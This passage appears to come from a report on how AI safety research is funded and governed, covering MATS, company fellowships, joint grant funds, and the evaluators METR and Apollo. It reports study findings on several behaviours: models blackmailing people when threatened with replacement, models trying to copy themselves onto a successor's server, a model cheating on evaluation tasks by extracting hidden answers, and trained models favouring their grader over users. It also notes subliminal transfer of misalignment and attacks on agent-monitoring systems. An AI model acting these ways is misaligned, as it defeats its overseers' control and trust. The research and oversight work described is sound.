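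Kidd said on Into AI Safety that he had tried from the start to understand how Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, decided what to fund, so that MATS could make the same kind of decision better. MATS then built its mentor selection committee from experts the funder consulted or would have consulted. He said Coefficient Giving liked the system and gave MATS more money.

The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, said this sounded like a warning sign, as if MATS were choosing mentors to please its funder. Kidd rejected that description. He said that MATS and its grant managers had often discussed which research to support in the early days, but that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting Coefficient Giving. Some other funders were choosier because they were looking for gaps Coefficient Giving had left.

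Kidd's account is believable, but it does not remove the concern. A funder need not approve each mentor if it already trusts the selection committee's judgement. This resembles Open Philanthropy's support for Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, where the funder chose someone who already agreed with it. There is also a good argument for the arrangement, since the experts a large funder consults may be the best available. But a question these experts overlook can be passed over twice, once when the funder awards grants and again when MATS chooses mentors.

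The main donors MATS thanked in 2024 included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, but no AI companies. The companies contribute their employees' time as mentors and, later, jobs. They could withdraw both, but MATS could replace many of the mentors, since it turned away more than half of those who applied to mentor in Winter 2024–25, and 115 people applied to mentor the following summer. Universities have the least leverage. MATS supports some mentors based at Berkeley, but it is not formally part of the university, and no university could shut it down by withdrawing.

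### Why fellows wanted company jobs

In a 2024 survey, MATS asked fellows which employers they wanted at a careers fair. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the top three choices, which set off a long argument on an online forum. A commenter who worked on AI policy suspected that most fellows could do more good by joining government institutes or independent evaluators, or by starting something new.

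Kidd offered several explanations. Many fellows were working on interpretability or oversight, and some of the best teams in those areas were inside companies. More people in the field had come to believe that the most useful alignment research would happen at companies, or at outside evaluators with privileged access to models. New organizations struggled to find money. He also warned that the survey asked whom to invite to a fair, not where people intended to work.

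The commenter replied that people probably want to work at companies because they like the companies' research, but also take up that kind of research because they want to work at companies. MATS also selects the mentors and the fellows, so it can't treat the fellows' interests as outside its control. Another fellowship, ERA, was devoting two-thirds of its places to governance, which showed that a programme could choose differently.

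Nanda defended the fellows' preference while admitting that his job at Google DeepMind made him biased. He argued that whoever builds the most powerful AI should have an excellent alignment team, and that some research requires direct access to the newest models. He also thought that inexperienced researchers learn more on a strong team than by founding an organization.

Interpretability was popular among applicants, which suggests that many were interested in it before MATS selected them. This does not settle the argument, because applicants may already have been thinking about jobs. MATS could learn more by comparing fellows' preferred employers before and after it cut interpretability. If fellows choose employers mainly by research topic, their preferences should have changed when the topics did.

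Kidd conceded that money and status might attract some fellows to companies, but said that mentors had rated 85 per cent of fellows at least 6 out of 10 for their motivation to reduce AI risk. Another commenter objected that many of those mentors worked at companies or closely with them. Kidd replied that 63 per cent of the fellows who scored 5 or less had a company mentor, compared with 27 per cent of the others.

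Those percentages are less striking than they look because the numbers are small. Mentors evaluated 56 fellows that winter, so the low-scoring group was probably about eight people, five of whom had company mentors. Kidd suggested that company mentors were stricter judges, that their fellows were less committed, or most likely both, but eight people are too few to tell.

Later evidence from employers makes the two-way explanation more plausible. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. Employers had too few senior staff to supervise beginners and could not risk hiring mistakes, so they relied heavily on references from people who had worked with a candidate. Fellowships provide such references. Technical employers also strongly preferred "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established agenda, to people who set new agendas.

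A fellow who wants a job therefore has good reason to join a mentor's existing project and do it well, even if no company discourages new questions. MATS thought training people who set new agendas might be worth more to the field, and most of the technical employers expected such people to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments.

MATS has responded with a residency for up to 30 people a year. One track is only for people ready to start a new research agenda or an organization to pursue one. MATS says the first residents will start in early 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will choose questions that the fellowships neglect.

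### What happened to the alumni

In August 2026 MATS reported 631 alumni. It said 75 per cent of those who had finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, and 10 per cent had co-founded an AI safety start-up that was still active. MATS did not explain how it had collected these figures. It had earlier put the share working in safety or security at 80 per cent for alumni who had finished before 2025. The difference may only mean that recent alumni were still studying or looking for work.

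Neither figure separates safety jobs at companies like OpenAI from those at universities or nonprofits, so the figures can't show whether MATS mainly trains staff for companies.

A 2024 survey is more detailed but covers fewer people. MATS reports that 72 alumni of its first four programmes responded, 46 per cent of the total. Of the respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Only one was working on capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. When asked how many of the safety jobs were at companies, MATS replied that it was researching this separately.

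Two more alumni in capabilities jobs responded too late to be counted in the statistics. According to descriptions MATS published, two of the three alumni in such jobs worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, though one of them also worked on alignment.

The 2024 survey implies that about 35 people work in safety for each one in capabilities. In a later discussion, someone from MATS put the ratio for all alumni at eight to one. The later figure may include different cohorts or define the jobs differently, but people whose careers fit a programme's mission are also more likely to answer its surveys. In its analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS warned that the sample was heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

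It is even harder to know what the fellows would have done without MATS. When the Winter 2023–24 cohort arrived, 37 per cent said they would otherwise have been doing alignment research, with or without a mentor, and another 21 per cent said they would have been working on something else at a technology company. MATS probably brought some people into the field, but for more than a third it changed at most the topic or quality of their work. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but that figure includes people who answered "possibly", which is a very weak claim.

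Individual cases are more persuasive. In a testimonial published by MATS, Hobbhahn, a former fellow, said that Apollo Research almost certainly would not exist without the programme. A mentor credited MATS with a whole line of work on steering vectors, a technique for changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. Both people may be generous to a programme that helped them, but a count of jobs would miss additions to a research agenda such as a new evaluator or a new technique.

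In September 2026, MATS advertised for an analyst to measure its results. *Impact Analyst* (2026), the job listing, admits that the organization's understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be", although it directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards research. The analyst is supposed to estimate how much one more fellow or mentor adds, and which past research bets were strong or weak. These are the right questions, but MATS made decisions about the field's topics for several years before it had good answers to them.

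### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. The company planned a pilot for March 2025 in which 10 to 15 fellows would spend six months on projects led by its researchers, without becoming employees. By late 2026 the programme was much larger, though each fellowship lasted four months. Anthropic reported that more than 200 fellows had taken part, that over 65 per cent had published work from the fellowship, and that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company full-time.

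Anthropic funds the Fellows Program and provides most of its mentors. The mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with them. Anthropic describes the projects as addressing some of its "highest priority" safety questions. The program is not a boundary organization by Guston's definition, because it answers only to Anthropic. It can still transfer knowledge, since fellows learn what worries the company's researchers and then publish most of what they find.

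Some of the fellows' projects have been useful to Anthropic and to outsiders. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, using only a handful of examples. This method became a key part of the company's protections for its more powerful models. Other fellows built a tool that partly reveals the steps a model takes towards an answer, and released it for anyone to use.

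Another group put 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, models from across the industry behaved harmfully, including by blackmailing people. Publishing this result is some evidence of Anthropic's openness, but it is weaker evidence than a study of a fault in Anthropic's models alone would be, because the result embarrassed its competitors just as much.

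The publication rate is also encouraging, but it leaves out about a third of fellows. Some were probably still working, and some projects probably failed for ordinary reasons. A list of unpublished projects, with the reasons, would show whether the company had ever held one back.

In August 2025, forum users argued about whether all of the programme's research counted as safety work. A critic singled out two papers from the latest round. One found that models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. The other described a way to train models on tasks without supplying correct answers, which could make the most advanced models more capable. A defender replied that research often goes in unexpected directions, and that it would be wasteful not to publish an interesting result because the work had drifted away from safety.

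Both had a reasonable case. Training without correct answers could help people supervise systems whose work they can't check, but it is also clearly useful for building better products. The "safety" label brings benefits, as in Gieryn's examples of boundary work, because it may attract applicants who would not want to help a company make its models more powerful. Anthropic could address much of the objection by telling applicants that some projects serve both purposes.

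One participant then said that people would naturally be suspicious of "cigarette safety" researchers at a tobacco company, and should be just as suspicious here. Another answered that many of the supervisors had worried about AI risk for years before they joined Anthropic, whereas tobacco scientists had not come from a movement against smoking. The first replied that billions of dollars in incentives can distort the judgement of even sincere people.

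The supervisors' history makes deliberate deception less likely. It offers less protection against a gradual drift towards questions that suit their employer, and the fellows are poorly placed to resist that drift. Even the participant who defended the supervisors did not expect junior people who wanted a job to stand up to a senior mentor. Many fellows have that reason to be agreeable, since more than a third of past fellows have gone on to work for Anthropic.

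### Subliminal learning

One of the Anthropic Fellows Program's best-known results came from a project on what the researchers called subliminal learning. Sam Marks of Anthropic supervised it jointly with Owain Evans, who works outside the company and has also mentored for MATS.

The experiment starts with a "teacher" model that has some trait, such as a preference for owls. The teacher generates sequences of numbers that have nothing to do with owls, and the researchers train a "student" model on them. The student develops the same preference. According to Anthropic, misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, and rigorous filtering of the data does not prevent it. The effect occurs only if the teacher and the student started from the same base model.

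This matters to any developer that trains new models on the output of older ones, because a fault could pass from one to the next through data that look harmless, and filtering out bad content would not remove it. The effect is limited to models that share a base model, so data from a developer's own earlier versions are more of a concern than data from a competitor's model.

Subliminal learning is a good example of knowledge transfer. The problem is relevant to how companies build models, and publishing the result alerted other developers to it. Evans's involvement also makes the result easier to trust, because he did not depend on Anthropic for his job and could have objected publicly if the company had interfered. This is only part of the protection that dual accountability is meant to provide, since he could not have replaced Anthropic's funding if the company had ended the project.

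It is unclear whether Marks, Evans or the fellows first proposed the question, so the project doesn't show that outside supervisors change what Anthropic's fellows study. The project may also be atypical, since an Anthropic employee encouraging people to apply in 2025 called the existence of outside mentors "a little-known fact".

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot in April 2026, to run from September to the following February. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, receive a stipend and computing support, and can use an office in Berkeley alongside fellows from other programmes. The priority areas include ethics and privacy as well as more technical subjects such as the oversight of AI agents. OpenAI gives the fellows credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems, so they can learn from their mentors which problems matter inside the company but can't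 study those problems in the internal systems themselves.

The timing of the announcement attracted suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow. According to the investigation, OpenAI had dissolved two teams working on the risks of very advanced AI and had dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. The fellowship already had an office and an application form, so OpenAI must have planned it before that day, but the investigation may have affected when OpenAI announced it. A more serious concern is that fellows who stay five months without internal access can't do the work of a permanent team.

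Google DeepMind researchers mentor MATS fellows, and one of them, Nanda, has supervised about 60, roughly a tenth of all MATS alumni. For summer 2026 he described his approach to interpretability as pragmatic, and was willing to use simple methods such as reading a model's written reasoning if they worked better than examining its internal activity. When a mentor with that many former fellows changes his mind about which methods are worth using, the field's work can change considerably even if the share of research labeled "interpretability" stays the same.

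## Joint research funds

A fellow's topic depends heavily on the mentor, who often works for a company with a stake in the answer. A joint research fund can put more distance between the company and the researcher. Donors pay into a common pot, an administrator publishes a call for proposals, and reviewers choose among the applicants. A company can pay for a study without deciding who does it, and the researcher has no single sponsor to please. The Health Effects Institute went further: two opposed sponsors funded it equally, and a separate committee reviewed its results.

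A donor who never reads an application can still steer a fund through the call for proposals, the choice of reviewers, the model access offered and the decision whether to renew. If a call covers only criminal misuse of AI, for example, reviewers will see no proposals on whether companies release models too early.

### Earlier programmes

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, opened a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon. Each promised up to $10 million over three years. The call covered transparency, accountability, harmful biases and ways to reduce them (AIwire, 2019). The foundation said that Amazon would have no role in selecting projects, but AIwire reports that the safeguards did little to reassure sceptics.

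One sceptic, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, named the programme at the start of a column in *Nature*, which the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Industry Shaping the Future of AI?* reprints. He argued that companies "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on how their systems affect society. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), he wanted governments to pay for independent research and to make companies share enough data to be held accountable.

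Keeping Amazon out of the selection does not answer Benkler's objection, because the call for proposals shapes the research before selection begins. The call was fairly broad, though, and a study of harmful bias could well have embarrassed Amazon, which was selling facial recognition software. But most of the subjects listed are properties of a system that engineers can measure and improve, unlike the question of whether Amazon should sell such software to the police. Reforming the grant process would not resolve Benkler's concern about data either, since a researcher with a public grant still can't examine a system that its owner keeps closed.

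Open Philanthropy took the same route four years later. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) named it as a partner, along with Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million to distribute to researchers. In an invitation to applicants, the NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the undesirable behaviours that the programme wanted to prevent. This is one of Open Philanthropy's main worries about advanced AI.

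The grants look more conventional than the phrase suggests. ExecutiveGov reports that 11 projects shared $10.9 million, and its examples include safety-aware learning algorithms and a way to train systems from specifications. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes another project, at a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory, on linking a system's original design to the way it adapts in use. These few examples can't represent all 11 projects, but they suggest that a donor's power is limited, because academics can answer a new call for proposals with the kind of work they already do.

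OpenAI kept more control over its Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme that it launched in December 2023 with support from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. OpenAI ran the programme itself and wrote the call, which asked for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. One listed topic was "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. OpenAI's Superalignment team published its first paper on that idea the day the programme launched. The grants therefore recruited outside researchers to the company's existing agenda. OpenAI dissolved the team five months later, so the recipients lost the people at the company most likely to use their results.

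### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, the association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced the AI Safety Fund that October, with an outside administrator. The four companies promised more than $10 million together with four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, who had also supported the Puerto Rico conference, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives the total but not each donor's share.

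The announcement also directed the fund mainly toward new ways to test models for dangerous abilities, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies had recently promised the White House to help outsiders find weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum presented the fund as part of keeping that promise. So the funders had chosen the broad topic before the Meridian Institute, the nonprofit administering the fund, asked for any proposals. Meridian's advisory committee was to include both company and independent experts.

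For its first round, in 2024, the fund approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition. It would pay only for research on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This rule is practical because researchers can usually study a model on the market without special permission. But it excludes models that a company has not released or uses only internally, for which an outside warning might come early enough to change a decision.

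The AI Safety Fund's open requests for proposals (RFPs) followed that winter. Its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity offered up to $600,000 for projects of a year or less. Its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which also covered AI-generated media, offered up to $500,000. All three stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticizing them would not rule out a grant. This promise is useful, but it does more to protect applicants who criticize a company than to support research on questions outside the calls.

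Of more than 100 proposals, 11 won grants totaling over $5 million. The table compares the calls with some of the winning projects listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, based only on the projects' titles.

| Call | Projects that match it | Topics in the call that no title mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Faculty AI: automated red teaming for biological risks. FutureHouse: benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model, making open models resist tampering |
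| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University: people's performance with and without AI tools. University of Illinois: risks from AI agents that operate a computer | Forecasts of AI's effect on cyberattacks, tests of phishing and similar deception |
| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI: oversight of networks of agents. University of Toronto: how sanctions regulate groups of agents | Verifying an agent's identity, authenticating AI-generated media |

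The funded projects kept close to the subjects in the calls. Seven of the 11 titles describe measuring what models can do or how safe they are, the purpose the donors had announced two years earlier. Reviewers had some discretion, since the calls welcomed other relevant topics and several listed topics went unfunded. For instance, a California Institute of Technology project on detecting disguised protein threats goes beyond the examples in the biosecurity call. Applicants write proposals to fit a call, so the match between calls and projects doesn't show that they would otherwise have studied something else.

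The portfolio includes some research that is not "safe" in Legg and colleagues' sense. Apollo Research, for example, won a grant to build monitors for scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues its own aims, and evidence of scheming could be very awkward for a developer. No project title concerns a company's decision to release a model or the effect of competition on safety. The calls asked for technical research, so researchers with such projects had little reason to apply.

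### When the administrator closed

In June 2025, five months after the first proposals were due, Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum took over the fund and named the winners that December. Applicants with one-year projects had waited almost a year for an answer, in a field where companies can replace a model within months.

The change also removed the outside body between the companies and the grants. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently"; the current version says that the Forum manages it directly. In a transfer notice, the fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may help the fund choose timely questions, but it also calls the fund's independence into question.

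Meridian was shutting down anyway, so this was not a takeover in the usual sense. But the Forum could have looked for another independent administrator, and the philanthropic donors evidently did not prevent the new arrangement. It is also unclear how much of the second round Meridian had decided before it left. The Forum's announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but names no reviewers. The Forum, which is the companies' own association, plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", and it now decides what counts as one.

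Research from the fund has already been useful to people outside the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a 322-question test by the nonprofit SecureBio on practical problems in virus research, which is available to regulators and academics as well as company safety teams. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but was waiting for a review of whether they were safe to publish. Both groups also won grants in the second round.

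Separately, the Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio were funding a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices perform advanced biological procedures. Independent experts in biosafety and national security were to review the results and decide whether and when to release them. Leaving that decision to outsiders is much better than leaving it to the companies, but the Forum's description includes no time limit.

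### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project's backers include public agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, private investors, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By February 2026 total funding had reached £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a figure for only one of the companies, OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

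The UK AI Security Institute wrote the research agenda. In its call, it asked how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Staff acknowledged in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that many of their detailed questions were about scalable oversight and debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had helped develop debate at OpenAI. Debate may have reached the agenda because it was promising, so an idea can move from a company to a public agenda without the company asking for anything.

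Staff also invited proposals outside their list and pointed applicants to other agendas, including those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" because it included information theory, game theory and cognitive science. Those subjects are less immediately useful for a company's next product than a new safety test would be.

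The advisers, who the UK AI Security Institute says will guide the project's direction, are mostly academics. They include Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the grants, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Another adviser, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes. These ties do not show that any adviser influenced a particular award, but publishing which advisers recused themselves from which decisions would make it easier to believe that none did.

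More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out how they were to proceed:

1. Applicants submitted a short proposal, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team's ability. The timetable allowed one week for this.
2. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks revising their plans with a "research sponsor".
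3. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the full applications.
4. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions.

The first cut removed about 700 proposals and left 101, of which 60 won funding. The institute's own idea of relevance therefore had more effect than anything the panel did later. The sponsors' help could also have changed a project's research questions, and for a newcomer from economics or mathematics this may have been as valuable as the money.

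Scoring by individual funders is a weaker point in the design. It is unclear from the guidance whether a low score from one company could block a proposal or only meant that another funder would pay for it. Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute had no such role. Anthropic and Amazon had been partners from the start, but OpenAI had little opportunity to shape the first round, since it announced its contribution in February 2026, five months after applications closed. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said its money would affect how many projects could be supported, but not how they were chosen.

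The institute describes three of the 60 projects in detail. LawZero is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, an approach close to the institute's interest in oversight. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. They will also test whether their method speeds up training, which companies would want whether or not it made models safer.

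These examples reflect the call's breadth more than its emphasis on debate, but the institute picked them to show variety. The wider list of fields, which includes learning theory and cognitive science, also matches the agenda. As with the AI Safety Fund, the public body or association that wrote the call largely set the subjects, and researchers chose the methods.

### Terms, access and renewal

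The table sets the two funds beside the NSF's safety programme.

| | NSF safety programme | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Four AI companies and four philanthropic donors | Governments, companies, investors and philanthropies |
| Who wrote the call | The NSF, with its donors as partners | Meridian, on a subject the donors had announced | The UK AI Security Institute |
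| Who reviews | Outside researchers | Reviewers the Forum has not named | The institute, then a separate panel, with optional scoring by funders |
| Rights over results | Universities can normally keep rights to inventions | The calls favour open release unless it would cause harm | With UK government money, the recipient owns the results and the government can reuse them |
| Length of commitment | Deadlines in 2023 and 2024, now closed | Two rounds, with projects of up to a year in the second | One round by late 2026 |

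Government grants also carry conditions. A sample contract from DSIT, the department that houses the institute, lets recipients spend the grant on publishing their results. But the department reviews each project monthly and can change its scope with reasonable written notice. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, and the department can stop paying if a recipient's employee brings it "into disrepute". Much of this is standard wording for British grants, and other funders in the coalition may use different terms. Still, a researcher on this contract has far less secure funding than Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley had with its five-year grants.

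The British government also wants AI companies to do well. When it launched the project, it said that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". A department that wants both safety and rapid adoption is a less natural opponent of AI companies than the EPA was of carmakers in 1980. It can check the companies on some questions, but it has its own reason to prefer research that makes AI easier to sell over research that argues for selling less of it.

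The fund may not be renewed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for another round would open that summer. It now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely", although it expects to offer other academic grants. An economist who moved into alignment for one of these projects may have to find another funder or return to economics, in which case the fund will have changed the agenda only briefly.

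The AI Safety Fund's calls offered only money, but the Alignment Project also provides computing resources and advice. Its grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud computing credits would be available. Recipients can also get advice from the institute's researchers and credits for using commercial models. This support lets academics run experiments that a university could seldom afford.

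Neither fund promised access to unreleased models in its call. The AI Security Institute's own staff have "priority access to top models", but the support it lists for grant recipients doesn't include that. Researchers don't need such access for mathematical work or for testing products already on sale, but those who want to know whether a company's next model is safe to release still have to ask the company for access.

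## Outside evaluators of AI models

METR and Apollo Research publish research and test AI models in cooperation with the companies that built them, sometimes before release. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Apollo is best known for its research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims.

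METR usually gives a model long tasks, such as writing and debugging software, and records which ones it completes. Apollo invents situations in which a model's goal conflicts with its developer's wishes. In one test from *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke and colleagues, 2024), a model working towards an assigned goal learned from files that its developer was about to replace it. Some models tried to copy themselves onto the server meant for their replacement.

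Outside evaluators don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download or buy. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone could download.

Outside evaluators often need more access to a closed model than its public version provides. If that version refuses a dangerous request, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. Only the developer can provide fuller access, or access early enough to affect the decision to release the model. According to Tech Policy Press, developers largely decide for themselves how to evaluate their models and what information to share with outsiders.

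### The terms of one evaluation

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with an unusually frank note on the terms. OpenAI gave METR:

- the finished model and a "railfree" version of it;
- the model's raw chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes before it answers;
- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
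- updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR pilot.

OpenAI did not pay for the evaluation. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the summary before METR could publish it. The two sides informally agreed that this review would look only for confidential information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

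The understanding seems to have held, but it was informal, and METR would have needed it most if it had found something OpenAI badly wanted to keep quiet.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 had the same approval terms. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025, six days before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later said that the public report left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about the interim report, and details of an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered. Sato said that none of these cuts affected the conclusions. The checklist is still an awkward omission, because METR said in its progress report for that summer that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading, and readers of the public report could not see those details.

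Some evaluators get deeper access, but only briefly. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one of its employees carried out with someone from Redwood Research. METR says both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. Exercises this short can't show whether the monitoring still works after the company changes its models.

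Secrecy also limits who can check the work inside METR. The organization sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to an unreleased model by a codename. This protects the companies and probably makes them more willing to cooperate, but colleagues who could raise useful objections may not know that the evaluation exists.

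### Opposite policies on company money

The two evaluators have reached opposite conclusions about taking payment from AI companies. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

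METR needs that much funding partly because it competes with AI companies for a small pool of staff. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, explained that the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. To judge those arguments, METR needs people who could otherwise work at the companies.

METR does accept another form of subsidy from companies, which provide "significant free tokens" (free use of their models) for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a company stopped doing so, METR could presumably buy a good deal of ordinary use with its $71 million in commitments, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

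Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid, as they are in more established industries. Apollo generally asks the organizations it evaluates for a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organization must stay out of its evaluation.

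Fees make Apollo less dependent on philanthropists, who have their own views about which risks matter. But a dissatisfied client can hire someone else next time, and a ban on outcome-based pay doesn't prevent that. The rule on separate grants also has a gap, because Apollo's grant for monitors of scheming came from the AI Safety Fund, whose donors include OpenAI and other AI companies. No single company awarded the grant, but some of the money may have come from companies that Apollo evaluates.

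METR's policy gives outsiders more reason to trust its financial independence. The two evaluators' access is about equally insecure, because a company can stop inviting either one.

### The time horizon as a shared measure

Evaluators also influence the companies. METR is best known for the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

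The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a time horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, meaning that it would fail about half the time on tasks of that length. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the time horizon was only 27 minutes.

The measure works as a boundary object because people can use it without agreeing on what it implies. Journalists use it to compare models, and forecasters extend its trend. Anthropic called it "one of the most widely cited capability assessments", in a passage quoted by the website Ftrain. It compared the measure with data from its own coding product, where 99.9 per cent of the model's uninterrupted turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures measure different things, since METR's tasks involve no human interaction and have no real consequences.

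A shared measure can stay in use after its tasks have become too easy. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at 98 per cent of the 82 tasks that take a person up to four minutes, so those tasks revealed almost nothing about the model. It called for tasks of 16 hours to five days, and for tests with the coding agents that engineers actually use. METR has since introduced harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, published in November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours.

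Longer tasks do not solve every problem, as the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
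| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It instead relied on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

METR has influenced company policy as well. It developed an early version of the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and says that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. It is now trying to widen its access in the same way, by publishing proposals for companies to adopt. METR wants to examine developers' internal incidents, whether their AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up AI research.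 Anthropic let it assess that last question in October 2026.

The companies' influence on METR is harder to see. METR concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities rather than its alignment because it judged, reasonably, that ability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk for current models. But METR also wrote that without "deep access to internal systems", outsiders cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, and an evaluator without such access will tend to work on questions it can answer.

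### Research that Apollo and the companies do together

Evaluators and developers work together even more closely on joint papers. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues). They studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. A model trained this way might learn to do what its users want, or only what its grader rewards, and the two can look the same during training.

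Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that had included no safety training. They taught each version to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

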